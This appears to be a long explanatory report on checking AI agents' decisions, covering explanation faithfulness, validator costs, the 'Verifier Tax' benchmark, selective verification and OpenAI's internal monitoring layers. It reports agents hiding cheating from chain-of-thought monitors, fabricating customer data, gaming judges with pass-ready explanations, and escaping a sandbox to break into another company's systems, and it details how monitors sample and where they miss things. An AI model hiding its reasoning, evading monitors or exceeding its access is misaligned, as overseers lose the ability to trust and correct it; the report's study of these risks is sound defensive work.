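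The gap largely disappeared when a tool computed the decision from the structure. For the laptop order, a program rather than the agent should therefore turn the completed checklist into an approval or a refusal. This guarantees that the checklist determines the outcome, but the agent may still have filled it in to suit the supplier it already preferred.

Reasoning does appear to control some agents' actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents moving around simple text-based grids. When they inserted the start of the reasoning from a different decision, the action followed the inserted text. Together, the experiments suggest that reasoning matters most when the model has no other way to reach the decision. Khanzadeh's agent could recall facts about the climate, but it usually had to work through a calculation.

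All these tests observe a model's outputs. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether the outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally.

### Predicting what the agent will do next

A manager who reads an explanation usually wants to know what to expect from the agent, and a tester can measure that directly. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) publishes the instructions for one version. A second LLM sees a question, the first model's answer and a new, related question. It has to predict the first model's answer, even if it would answer differently itself. It does this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. If A₀ is its accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, a natural score is

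G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the net share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects. If a reader predicts 70 of 100 new orders correctly without the explanation and 80 with it, G is 10/30, or about 33 percent.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gains were 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Even for the best models, about two-thirds of the wrong predictions remained.

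The result depends heavily on the new cases. If supplier 207 is both first in the catalogue and cheapest in all of them, the false explanation "I chose the cheaper quote" will still let the reader predict every order correctly. The tester has to include orders where the cheapest supplier is listed second or third. On those orders, the false explanation would make the reader's predictions worse, and G would be negative.

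Asking the agent about itself may have no special advantage. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. Each model was trained on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did when trained on the same data. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

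### Explanations made to pass

If agents benefit when their explanations pass a test, they may learn to write explanations that pass, whether or not those explanations state the real reasons. This can happen without any plan to deceive. If training rewards the purchasing agent for explanations that the judge accepts, and the judge more often accepts those that mention price comparisons, the agent will mention price more often, whether or not it compares prices more often.

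The best-known evidence for this comes from OpenAI, where Baker and colleagues in 2025 penalized a model during training when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating at programming tasks but stopped writing down that it intended to.

Training can also make reasoning more informative if the reward depends on the right thing. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model when its reasoning allowed a second LLM to predict what it would answer after a change to the question. For instance, they added a professor's supposed opinion to a question. If the opinion changed the model's answer, its reasoning earned a reward for admitting this, and otherwise for not claiming any influence. Hase and Potts scored the second LLM by

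√(true positive rate × (1 − false positive rate)),

so that it could not do well by suspecting every answer. Training raised this score by 35 points. The model remained free to defer to professors, as long as its reasoning said so.

The improvement was narrow. On more general changes to the question, the second LLM's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The training also did not carry over to hints against an answer instead of for it, which suggests that the model had partly learned to report one familiar kind of influence. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak readers predict what the model would do, but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often false.

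The OpenAI experiment and that of Hase and Potts probably had different results because they rewarded different things. Baker and colleagues' monitor judged the text, so the model could earn the reward by changing only what it wrote. Hase and Potts compared the text with the model's behaviour on a second question, so sounding good did not help. A company that wants to reward its purchasing agent for explanations should therefore change the catalogue or the prices, run the agent again, and reward explanations that predicted the result.

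Another approach is to show the automated graders that assign rewards during training only the model's answer or action, and hide its chain of thought. The model then gains nothing directly from reasoning that looks innocent, and monitors can still read the reasoning when the system is in use. The protection is incomplete because the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded text, so if it learns to leave something out of the graded text, it may also leave it out of the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also rules out Hase and Potts's approach of rewarding it for accuracy.

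The purchasing agent could write both a justification, which the budget agent grades, and working notes, which never affect the purchasing agent's reward. An investigator would read the notes only when an order went wrong. But if the company then trains the agent to avoid whatever the investigator found in the notes, they will affect its reward just as the justification does.

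## The cost of checking every decision

The company can have the budget agent check every order and its justification before the order goes through. The bill for this continuous verification has five parts, and the price of computation may be one of the smaller ones. For one order it comes to

C = J + V + wT + aR + fF.

J is the cost of producing the justification, and V is the cost of checking it. T is the time the order waits for a verdict, and w is the cost per minute of delay. The validator correctly rejects a share a of all orders, and redoing each one costs R. It wrongly rejects a share f, and each false alarm costs F. The figures in this table are invented.

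| Part of the bill | Assumption | Cost per order |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the justification (J) | Tokens for the claims and file references | $0.05 |
| Checking it (V) | One call to an LLM judge and a few lookups | $0.05 |
| Waiting (wT) | 2 minutes at $0.10 a minute | $0.20 |
| Redoing bad orders (aR) | 4 in 100 orders, at $5 each | $0.20 |
| False alarms (fF) | 2 in 100 orders, at $15 each | $0.30 |
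| Total (C) | | $0.80 |

A false alarm costs more than a correct rejection here because the purchasing agent has nothing to fix in a good order, so a manager has to overrule the validator. With these figures, halving the price of computation would save 5 cents per order, while halving the false alarms would save 15 cents.

If 5 percent of orders break a rule and the validator catches 80 percent of those, as in the earlier example, it stops 4 violations per 100 orders. Checking every order is worthwhile if a violation costs the company more than $0.80/0.04 = $20.

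### More agents and longer runs

If n agents all check one another's decisions, each round takes n(n − 1) checks, whereas a single separate validator needs only n. With ten agents, that is 90 checks instead of 10. But if the nine agents checking each decision share mistakes as much as the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, they are equivalent to only about 1.6 independent checkers.

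The length of a run matters too. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and writes 500 tokens at each. A validator that reads each step once reads 25,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole record at every step, it reads 500 tokens, then 1,000, and so on up to 25,000, for a total of

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 637,500 tokens.

Doubling the run to 100 steps would double the number of tokens processed if each step is read once, but almost quadruple it if all earlier steps are reread at each new step. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. If reread text cost a tenth of the normal price, the 50-step run with rereading would cost as much as about 86,000 new tokens, still more than three times the cost of reading each step once.

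Reading each step on its own uses few tokens, but it misses violations that span several steps, such as the split purchase of 60 laptops. The validator can instead keep a short record of what still matters, such as how many of each laptop model have been ordered this week. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) measured how much this can shorten prompts for questions about long lists of facts. Prompts containing the full text grew from 6,000 to 114,500 tokens as the lists got longer, while a program that tracked which statements depended on which needed prompts of 97 to 174 tokens. The facts came in a fixed format, so the program could record them without an LLM. With ordinary prose, the company would also have to pay for a model to extract the facts.

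False alarms also accumulate over a run. If the validator wrongly rejects 1 percent of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it will stop about 39 percent of sound 50-step runs at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To keep that share below 5 percent, it could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 1,000, although an error rate of one in 100 would look excellent in a test on single decisions.

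### Measured costs

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives a formula for the waiting time:

time to verified answer = Σ (τ_llm + τ_tool + τ_verify).

A run's total time is the sum of the time that the model, the tool and the check take at each step, with retries counted as further steps. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a call to an LLM judge took 1.2 seconds on average, while checks by ordinary programs took at most a few milliseconds per action. Over 50 steps, the judge would add about a minute and the programs a fraction of a second.

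Most of the cost comes from LLM calls. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a guard for programming agents that asks an LLM to judge critical system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system). The guard made 7.8 of these judgments per task, which raised the cost by 38 percent and the time from 60 to 108 seconds. A rival system, AgentSentinel, made 63.7 LLM calls per task and raised the cost by 364 percent. In both systems, each call added about 5 or 6 percent to the cost. A third system that used only rules cost nothing to run and added very little time. These percentages look large partly because the agent was cheap to run; the 38 percent increase was about a third of a cent.

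A system may need an LLM only once, to translate its rules into a form that a program can check. *VIGIL* (2026) uses an LLM to turn written instructions into logic, and a solver then tests the agent's actions against that logic. This added 4.38 seconds to an average run. The LLM call took 92.5 percent of that time, but the company can store the result for later runs.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) gives dollar figures for stronger models in simulated airline customer service. Adding a verifier to 200 conversations raised the total cost from $10.83 to $13.08 (21 percent) with GPT 5.4, from $47.07 to $50.26 (7 percent) with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from $18.48 to $19.86 (7 percent) with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The verifier checked only actions that would change data, not lookups.

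At the other extreme, a single verifier in *Sherlock* (2025) raised the cost of one output up to 53.2 times. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the systems can't be compared on cost because researchers report overhead in such different units. Designers should probably measure the overhead on their own tasks before relying on any of these figures.

### The Verifier Tax

A rejection also affects whether the agent finishes its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. A simulated customer asks for something like a flight change or a refund, and the agent uses software tools to look up and change records while following a written policy.

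The researchers compared three architectures:

- **Tool-Calling:** one LLM chooses each action, and the system carries it out immediately.
- **Triad:** the same LLM plays three roles. A planner chooses the next step, an actor turns it into an action, and a verifier accepts or rejects the action using general rules of good practice.
- **Triad-Safety:** this is the same as Triad, except that the verifier's instructions also include the policy rules.

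After a rejection, the actor received the verifier's criticism and could try again, with up to three attempts per turn. The researchers tested each architecture with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times each for every combination of architecture and model, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

An episode was a success if the final database matched the correct one, and a safe success if the agent also committed no violations. Violations were changing records before verifying the customer's identity, carrying out an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit approval, and making up data such as a customer number.

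| Model and domain | Architecture | Success (%) | Safe success (%) | LLM calls | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | Tool-Calling | 22.7 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 32.5 |
| | Triad | 25.3 | 0.7 | 24.6 | 86.3 |
| | Triad-Safety | 23.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 90.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | Tool-Calling | 21.2 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 32.1 |
| | Triad | 20.0 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 82.0 |
| | Triad-Safety | 21.5 | 0.6 | 26.3 | 83.3 |
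| GLM-4-9B, airline | Tool-Calling | 28.7 | 0.7 | 18.0 | 58.3 |
| | Triad | 26.0 | 5.3 | 30.1 | 130.2 |
| | Triad-Safety | 25.3 | 4.7 | 29.7 | 128.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | Tool-Calling | 4.9 | 2.6 | 18.4 | 52.9 |
| | Triad | 5.5 | 4.4 | 31.0 | 114.3 |
| | Triad-Safety | 5.5 | 2.9 | 29.7 | 107.7 |

The architectures with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many LLM calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Token use grew faster than the number of calls because each call also included the earlier plans and criticisms. Some episodes used far more tokens than the average. With GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, one Triad episode in 20 used about 355,000 tokens or more.

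Overall success hardly changed, and only one of the twelve safe success rates was above 5 percent. GLM-4-9B improved most clearly on airline tasks, where safe successes rose from about 1 to about 8 in 150 episodes. Tokens used per safe success fell there from 8.7 million to 2.4 million, so the checks were arguably worth the tokens they used, though a few episodes either way would change the result. Giving the verifier the policy rules did not consistently improve results.

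### Why interception did not produce safe completion

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier stopped 94.1 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals in the retail tasks. Yet almost none of the model's successes in those tasks were safe, probably mainly because the verifier's instructions excluded the most common violation.

In one episode without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent made up a name and postcode, "John Doe" at 12345, and searched for the account. The search worked. Sah and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B made up data in 93.7 percent of its retail episodes. But the published instructions required the verifier to approve every search for a customer's identity, because the agent needs such searches to verify anyone. A verifier that followed them would have approved the John Doe search.

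The 94 percent figure therefore can't cover all the violations. Across both models and domains, the verifier rejected proposals about 1.2 times per episode. If those rejections had caught 94 percent of all violations, fewer than one episode in ten would have contained a violation that the verifier missed. The figure probably measures how well the verifier enforced its own instructions, not how well those instructions covered the policy.

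Sah and colleagues blame the agents' inability to recover from a rejection. They report that GPT-OSS-20B completed the task after about 21 percent of interventions in the airline cases, and that almost none of the retail cases succeeded after an intervention. The retail figure for that model is based on only three safety rejections. A separate measure in the same table, "policy recovery", was 6 to 17 percent for retail.

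Even without a rejection or a tool error, the agents succeeded in only 21.3 percent of episodes. With just a rejection, they succeeded in 18.7 percent. The comparison is rough because it mixes both models and both domains, but it suggests that rejections alone did little damage. Tool errors did more, lowering success to 13.1 percent on their own and to 7.7 percent when combined with a rejection.

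These results may not apply to a company's own agents. The models have about 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, and the systems built on them failed at least 70 percent of their tasks, so a business would be unlikely to deploy them. The same model also served as both actor and verifier, so the two were likely to make the same mistakes. Sah and colleagues leave open whether stronger models would recover more often.

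The turn limits affect comparisons between the two models, because GPT-OSS-20B had 15 turns per episode and GLM-4-9B had 30. Counting only GLM-4-9B's first 15 turns lowered its airline success by 5 to 11 percentage points. More turns would probably not have helped GPT-OSS-20B much. In a separate retail experiment, raising its limit from 15 to as many as 80 turns increased its success only from 3.2 to 5.2 percent. But it succeeded about 21 percent of the time in the main retail runs, so something besides the turn limit must have differed between the two experiments.

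The overhead figures for Triad also include its planner. No version had the planner or the verifier alone, so the study can't show how much overhead the verifier added. If each role made one call per turn, about half of the extra calls came from the planner. In *PolicyGuard*, which left planning unchanged and checked only some actions, the increases were 7 to 21 percent, which suggests that a verifier by itself can add much less.

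### What to do with a rejected proposal

If the validator returns only "rejected", the purchasing agent has to guess what was wrong. The validator should also return the rule, the failed claim, the value in the record, and the permitted next steps. For the order with the hidden warranty charge, it could return: "The total with warranty is $50,800, which exceeds the $50,000 limit. Quote Q1 lists the warranty at $120 per laptop. Use quote Q2, at $48,400 in total, or ask the finance manager for an exception."

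In one of the successful recoveries in Sah and colleagues' study, the agent tried to change a flight before verifying the customer's identity. The verifier sent a message of this kind, telling the agent to use a passport number, or an email address and postcode. The agent asked the customer for these details and completed the task safely. Detailed messages are riskier if the validator relies on the agent's own statements, because the agent learns what to write. They are fairly safe if the validator looks up the values in records that the agent cannot edit.

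Sometimes no compliant version of the action exists, and the validator should report that too. In another episode, a customer demanded a full refund for a basic ticket, claiming to have bought it ten hours earlier. The record showed that the customer had bought it more than 24 hours earlier, without insurance. After the verifier blocked the refund, the agent denied the request and transferred the customer to a human, which the benchmark counted as a success.

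More retries would have helped very little. In more than 95 percent of the 2,414 cases where the verifier rejected a proposal, it accepted what the agent did next. The agent used up all three attempts in only 28 episodes, and the verifier gave the same reason each time. It seems sensible to allow one retry, and another only if the reason for the rejection has changed.

Retries also give a bad proposal more chances to get through. Suppose the validator misses 6 percent of violations, and the agent rewords the same forbidden order after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the validator has about a 17 percent chance (1 − 0.94³) of accepting the order within three attempts. This is mainly a problem with LLM judges, because a program that looks up the total returns the same result however the order is worded.

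When an agent ran out of attempts, the study's system accepted its last proposal so that the episode could continue. The researchers counted any resulting violation as unsafe, and treating those episodes as failures would have changed the outcome of only one. In a purchasing system, however, the same rule would let an agent place any order by submitting it three times. The system should instead refuse the order or pass it to a person, especially if the company can't reverse it. If agents get stuck in 1.4 percent of cases, as they did in the study, a person would have to handle about 14 out of every 1,000.

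Some rejections are avoidable. Sah and colleagues suggested checking the format of a tool call before sending it, since tool errors and rejections were worst when they occurred together. They also proposed, but did not test, a "strict grounding gate", a program that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session. This gate would have stopped the John Doe search with almost no extra computation.

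### Monitoring inside AI companies

AI companies face the same choices with their own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour during the test. In its August report, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring the chain of thought in all workloads where a model has access to tools.

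According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, by 29 October OpenAI was monitoring every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitored most workloads of the models it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking, all internal use of its coding agent Codex, and some use by customers.

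OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the system into four layers, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains them. The first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. An LLM then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases. The system may investigate further before it alerts a person. Because the probes may miss something, the LLM also reviews a random 5 percent of the activity they don't flag. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to the LLM.

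The reviewer checks those two kinds of traffic at the end of each turn, when the agent may already have used its tools several times. A validator such as the budget agent has to give its verdict earlier. Codex does this in its optional "auto-review" mode, where another model examines tool calls that need special permissions and blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face incident.

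OpenAI's rule for unresolved alerts is the opposite of the default in *The Verifier Tax*. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In September, the monitors detected within 15 minutes that an agent had reached the internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI replayed the July incident and got an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape, but Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent test of that result.

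OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring at "roughly 20%" of the compute used to run the monitored models, though the share varies considerably between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the company won't pass the cost on to customers and did not say how much of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored 30%, the overhead would be 6% of the total. The figure leaves out staff time and paused training runs.

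A company that rents its LLM may not be able to match that 20 percent. Activation probes add little computation because they read values the model computes anyway, but they need access to the model's internals, which providers don't usually give customers. The company would have to start with an LLM that reads the agent's text, or with programs that check the agent's claims.

Reading an agent's reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Both are imperfect indicators, but together they suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. One possible response is to use a smaller model that reasons at greater length, which takes more computation.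 OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

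## Choosing which decisions to check

A company that can't afford to check every order carefully has to choose which ones to check. Suppose the budget agent's program already does the arithmetic and the lookups on every order, because those cost almost nothing. For the expensive check, a buyer opens both quotes, reads the small print and phones the supplier if something is unclear, at a cost of $6 an order. The company could send her only the orders that a cheap judge flags as doubtful, check the workflow steps where mistakes do the most damage, or train a small model to spot the steps that need checking. All three methods assume that the purchasing agent makes honest mistakes and isn't trying to get past the check.

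### Letting a cheap score decide

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, call the cheap check weak verification and the expensive one strong verification. The weak verifier gives each response a score W between 0 and 1. The system then accepts the response, rejects it, or pays for the strong check and follows its verdict, which the theory treats as always right. The best rule minimises

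Pr(check) + λ₁ Pr(accept | wrong) + λ₂ Pr(reject | right).

The first term is the share of responses that get the strong check. The second term contains the share of wrong responses that the system accepts without that check, and the third contains the share of right responses that it rejects without it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each kind of error counts relative to use of the strong check.

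To find the rule, assume that the scores are calibrated, so that 70 percent of the responses with a score of 0.7 are right. A response with score W is then wrong with probability 1 − W. Let α₀ be the share of all responses that are wrong and α₁ the share that are right. At score W, the three options cost

- 1 for checking,
- (λ₁/α₀)(1 − W) for accepting,
- (λ₂/α₁)W for rejecting.

The objective divides by α₀ and α₁ because it counts errors as shares. If only a few responses are wrong, each one accepted is a large share of the wrong responses. The best rule picks the option that adds least to the objective at each score, so it rejects below α₁/λ₂, accepts above 1 − α₀/λ₁, and checks in between.

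Suppose 20 percent of orders break a rule, so α₀ = 0.2 and α₁ = 0.8, and set both weights to 2. Accepting then costs 10(1 − W) and rejecting costs 2.5W.

| Score W | Check | Accept | Reject | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 7.00 | 0.75 | Reject |
| 0.70 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.75 | Check |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.38 | Accept |

The budget agent should reject orders that score below 0.4, accept those above 0.9, and send the rest to the buyer.

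A manager may find it easier to choose the thresholds in dollars. If a check costs $6, the weights above put the cost of a wrong acceptance at $60 and the cost of a wrong rejection at $15. In general, if a check costs c, a wrong acceptance costs L and a wrong rejection costs F, the company should reject orders that score below c/F and accept orders that score above 1 − c/L. With losses of $60 and $15, a check that costs more than $12 isn't worth buying at any score. If a wrong acceptance costs $6,000 instead, the upper threshold rises to 0.999, and a judge would have to distinguish orders that are 99.9 percent safe from orders that are 99 percent safe. Few judges can do that, so when wrong acceptances are very expensive, the company in effect checks every order it doesn't reject.

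### What makes a cheap score useful

The rule loses money if the scores are badly calibrated. If orders that score 0.95 comply only 80 percent of the time, accepting one costs 2 on average instead of 0.5, twice the price of checking it.

The scores have to be sharp, or often close to 0 or 1, as well as calibrated. A judge that gives every order a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated if 80 percent of orders comply, but it sends all of them to the buyer.

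Kiyani and colleagues measured the sharpness and calibration of an LLM's scores for answers to mathematics problems. The scores were very sharp on the easy problems, where their average distance from 0.5 was 0.467 out of a maximum of 0.5. On the hardest problems, the average distance was 0.358. But the scores on the easy problems were not well calibrated. They had a mean squared error of 0.089. Because 92.2 percent of the answers were right, giving every answer a score of 0.922 would have produced an error of about 0.072.

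The cheap check also doesn't have to be an LLM. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that verify citations and found that one rule-based tool performed about as well as the LLMs, though LLMs cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools. The LLMs were worth their cost mainly where errors were common or where people reviewed the flagged citations afterwards. Where errors are rare, most flags are false alarms, as with METR's detector of clue use.

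### Adjusting the thresholds as orders arrive

Since scores are often miscalibrated, and orders change over time, Kiyani and colleagues also give an online version, Selective Strong Verification, which doesn't rely on calibration. For the purchasing system it would work as follows:

1. The company sets a target for each kind of error, for example to accept no more than 5 percent of the bad orders without a check and to reject no more than 5 percent of the good ones. It also picks two starting thresholds.
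2. Orders that score between the thresholds go to the buyer.
3. Orders above the upper threshold go through and orders below the lower one fail, except that the buyer also gets a small random sample of both.
4. When the buyer finds a bad order, the program moves the upper threshold. It raises the threshold if the order had scored above it and lowers it slightly if not. With a 5 percent target, the basic step up is 19 times as large as the step down, so the threshold settles where about 5 percent of bad orders score above it. Good orders move the lower threshold in a similar way.

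The program gives more weight to the buyer's verdicts on the random sample. If she checks one in ten of the high-scoring orders, each verdict counts ten times, because it also represents nine orders that nobody checked.

Without the random sample, the system could go wrong permanently. Suppose the judge starts giving 0.95 to every order with a hidden warranty charge. All of these orders would go through, the buyer would never see one, and the thresholds would never move. (Random checks can also deter an agent from lying, but here they only provide information.)

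A smaller sample saves money but slows learning. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) measured this for a related method on mathematics problems. Checking a random tenth of the answers cut the number of checks from 2,000 to 199, but the system needed about 705 answers instead of 70 before it could certify that its error rate was below the chosen limit.

The online version comes with a proof that neither error rate will exceed its target by more than a certain margin, whatever orders arrive. That margin is too wide to reassure a company of ordinary size. With a one-in-ten sample, a step size of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, it is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 bad orders and about 3 after 100,000. In practice the method did much better. On the mathematics problems with a target of 5 percent, the final error rates were between 4.3 and 5.3 percent.

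### How many checks it saved

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. A second LLM scored each move, and the strong check was a program that compared the move with the solution.

| Method | Puzzles solved (%) | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2 | 5.32 |
| Selective, 1% error targets | 43.1 | 2.87 |
| Selective, 5% error targets | 42.1 | 2.06 |
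| Selective, 20% error targets | 36.2 | 0.76 |
| Cheap score only | 33.6 | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from the first two checks per puzzle. Going from 2.06 checks to 5.32 added only 2.1 percentage points. Selective checking reduced the number of checks by less on the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores were less sharp. It got 60 percent right with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking everything got 63.5 percent right with 2.8.

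In both experiments the strong check had access to the correct answers. A company does not have them, and its buyer will sometimes miss a bad order. The system would then count that order as good and adjust its thresholds accordingly.

The rule also uses only the score, so its error rates are averages over all orders. If 5 of every 100 bad orders contain hidden warranty charges, the system could accept all 5 and still meet a 5 percent target. A company that cares about a particular mistake should give it separate thresholds or a separate check. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) goes somewhat beyond a single score by choosing, for each query, which of several lightweight verifiers to use and whether to use the resource-intensive one.

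### Letting the position in the workflow decide

The score estimates whether a step is wrong, but not how much an error there would affect later steps. Suppose one agent in the purchasing workflow reads the staff request, two others each get a quote, a fourth compares the quotes, and a fifth writes the order. If the first agent reads 40 laptops as 400, the order will be wrong even if every later step is done correctly.

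*Sherlock*, a system from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, estimates this harm by fault injection. The researchers ran a workflow normally, then damaged one step, reran everything after it, and measured how much the accuracy of the final result fell. The damage was a changed instruction, missing context from earlier steps, or a wrong output. They matched the mix to the failure frequencies that Cemri and colleagues had found in real runs, so about half the faults were wrong outputs.

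Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs, faults in the last step did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did less because later steps could often correct them. Middle steps that combined several inputs were more vulnerable than those with one input, while the number of steps that used a step's output made little difference. The resulting rule is short:

1. Check the last step.
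2. If the budget allows, check the first step.
3. Spend what is left on the middle steps, starting with those that have the most inputs.

If the company could make only three checks, it would check the finished order, the reading of the request and the comparison of the quotes. With the same number of checks, this rule gave more accurate results than choosing steps at random or spacing the checks evenly.

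The finding about the last step follows partly from the test's design. If the researchers replace the final output with a wrong one, the result must be wrong, since no later step can repair it. The test also measures how much harm a step's failure does, but not how often the step fails. If the order-writing step only copies fields into a form and almost never makes a mistake, the company may do better to check the agents that read the quotes. It should multiply each step's harm by its failure rate, which it can estimate from its own logs.

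### Choosing a verifier for each step

A badly chosen verifier can be expensive and still make the results worse. In *Sherlock*'s tests, a single verifier raised the cost by up to 53 times, as mentioned earlier, and the time for one output by up to 28.9 times. On a set of tool-use tasks, an agent without verification was right 65.8 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 39.7 percent when a judge model wrote a new answer based on several attempts, probably because the judge often did not follow the required format. When the same model only picked one of the attempts, accuracy rose to 71.4 percent.

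The system therefore trains a small model to choose a verifier for each step based on the task's text. The training favours the verifier for which accuracy gain minus λ times cost is highest, where λ is the weight the company gives to cost.

The three headline results have different baselines. Accuracy rose by an average of 18.3 percent compared with no verification. Verification cost fell by 26.0 percent compared with AFlow, which searches for a good workflow by trial and error. Time fell by up to 48.7 percent compared with the same system when it waits for each check to finish. The 48.7 percent figure comes from one benchmark of programming tasks, and on the other two benchmarks the average time to a verified result fell by 21.9 and 30.6 percent.

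### Working ahead while a check is pending

Speculative execution saves time by starting the next steps as soon as a step finishes, while a verifier checks that step's output in the background. The system keeps the later work if the verifier confirms the output. If the verifier changes it, the system performs a rollback, discarding everything that depended on the original output and running those steps again.

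This pays off if the verifier usually leaves the output alone. *Sherlock* found that the verified answer commonly matched the original in 60 to 80 percent of cases or more on instruction, programming and mathematics tasks. On tool-use tasks, the figure was as low as 10 to 13 percent for some verifiers. If m is the chance of a match, the expected waste is

(1 − m) × (cost of the steps run in advance, including their checks).

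Suppose a check takes two minutes, and in that time the system can finish three more steps, each taking 30 seconds and costing 5 cents. If the check fails, the 15 cents spent on those steps is wasted. If it passes, the system has saved 90 seconds, which is also worth 15 cents at $0.10 a minute. When m, the probability that the check passes, is 0.8, the expected waste is 0.2 × 15 = 3 cents and the expected saving is 0.8 × 15 = 12 cents. When m is 0.13, the expected waste is about 13 cents and the expected saving only about 2, so the system should wait.

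The system also has to decide whether a change is large enough to require a rollback. For instruction and tool-use tasks, *Sherlock* measures how many words the original and revised outputs share, in order, and keeps the later work if they are similar enough. This measure failed on programming and mathematics, where nearly identical texts can mean different things, so for those tasks the system rolls back whenever the verifier revises an output. A purchase order has the same problem. If the verifier corrects a price from $1,150 to $1,510, nearly every word stays the same, but the total rises from $46,000 to $60,400. The company should compare the numbers rather than the wording.

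A rollback can discard a draft, but it can't undo a payment, an email sent to a supplier or a file deletion. The purchasing agents could plan the delivery or draft the supplier's email while the buyer reads the quotes, but they must not send anything until she has finished. They should also keep unverified results out of shared records, since another agent might act on a price before the rollback.

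The company can enforce this before the system runs. *Agentproof* (2026) treats a workflow as a graph and reports any path it finds that leads to a sensitive tool without passing through a human step. For the laptops, the designer would list "send order" as a sensitive tool, and the search would reveal any branch that skips the buyer, such as a forgotten one for urgent orders. The search can confirm that the workflow includes her approval, but not that she reads the quotes before giving it.

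### Training a model to pick the steps

A coding agent decides its next step as it goes, so the designer has no fixed workflow to analyse. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to read each proposed action, such as a shell command or an edit, and score it from 0 to 1. If the score meets a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, the model scores all the candidates, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score.

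To train the small model, the researchers took 500 successful runs by two stronger agents and had several models propose different actions at the same steps. They carried out each action in a copy of the environment and showed the results to GPT-5.6, which scored the actions. This produced 30,000 labelled actions from 6,000 steps. The small model learned to predict the scores without seeing the results.

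The test used 500 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Verified. Costs are relative to the same agent without verification.

| What gets checked | MiniMax-M2.7: solved (%) | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.5 | 1.00 | 72.6 | 1.00 |
| Three complete runs, keeping the best | 75.9 | 3.50 | 74.3 | 4.19 |
| Every step, judged by the agent's own model | 75.3 | 3.35 | 72.7 | 3.99 |
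| Every step, judged by the untrained small model | 76.4 | 2.26 | 72.5 | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, untrained small model | 76.9 | 1.20 | 73.6 | 1.17 |
| Selected steps, trained small model | 77.2 | 1.09 | 74.3 | 1.13 |

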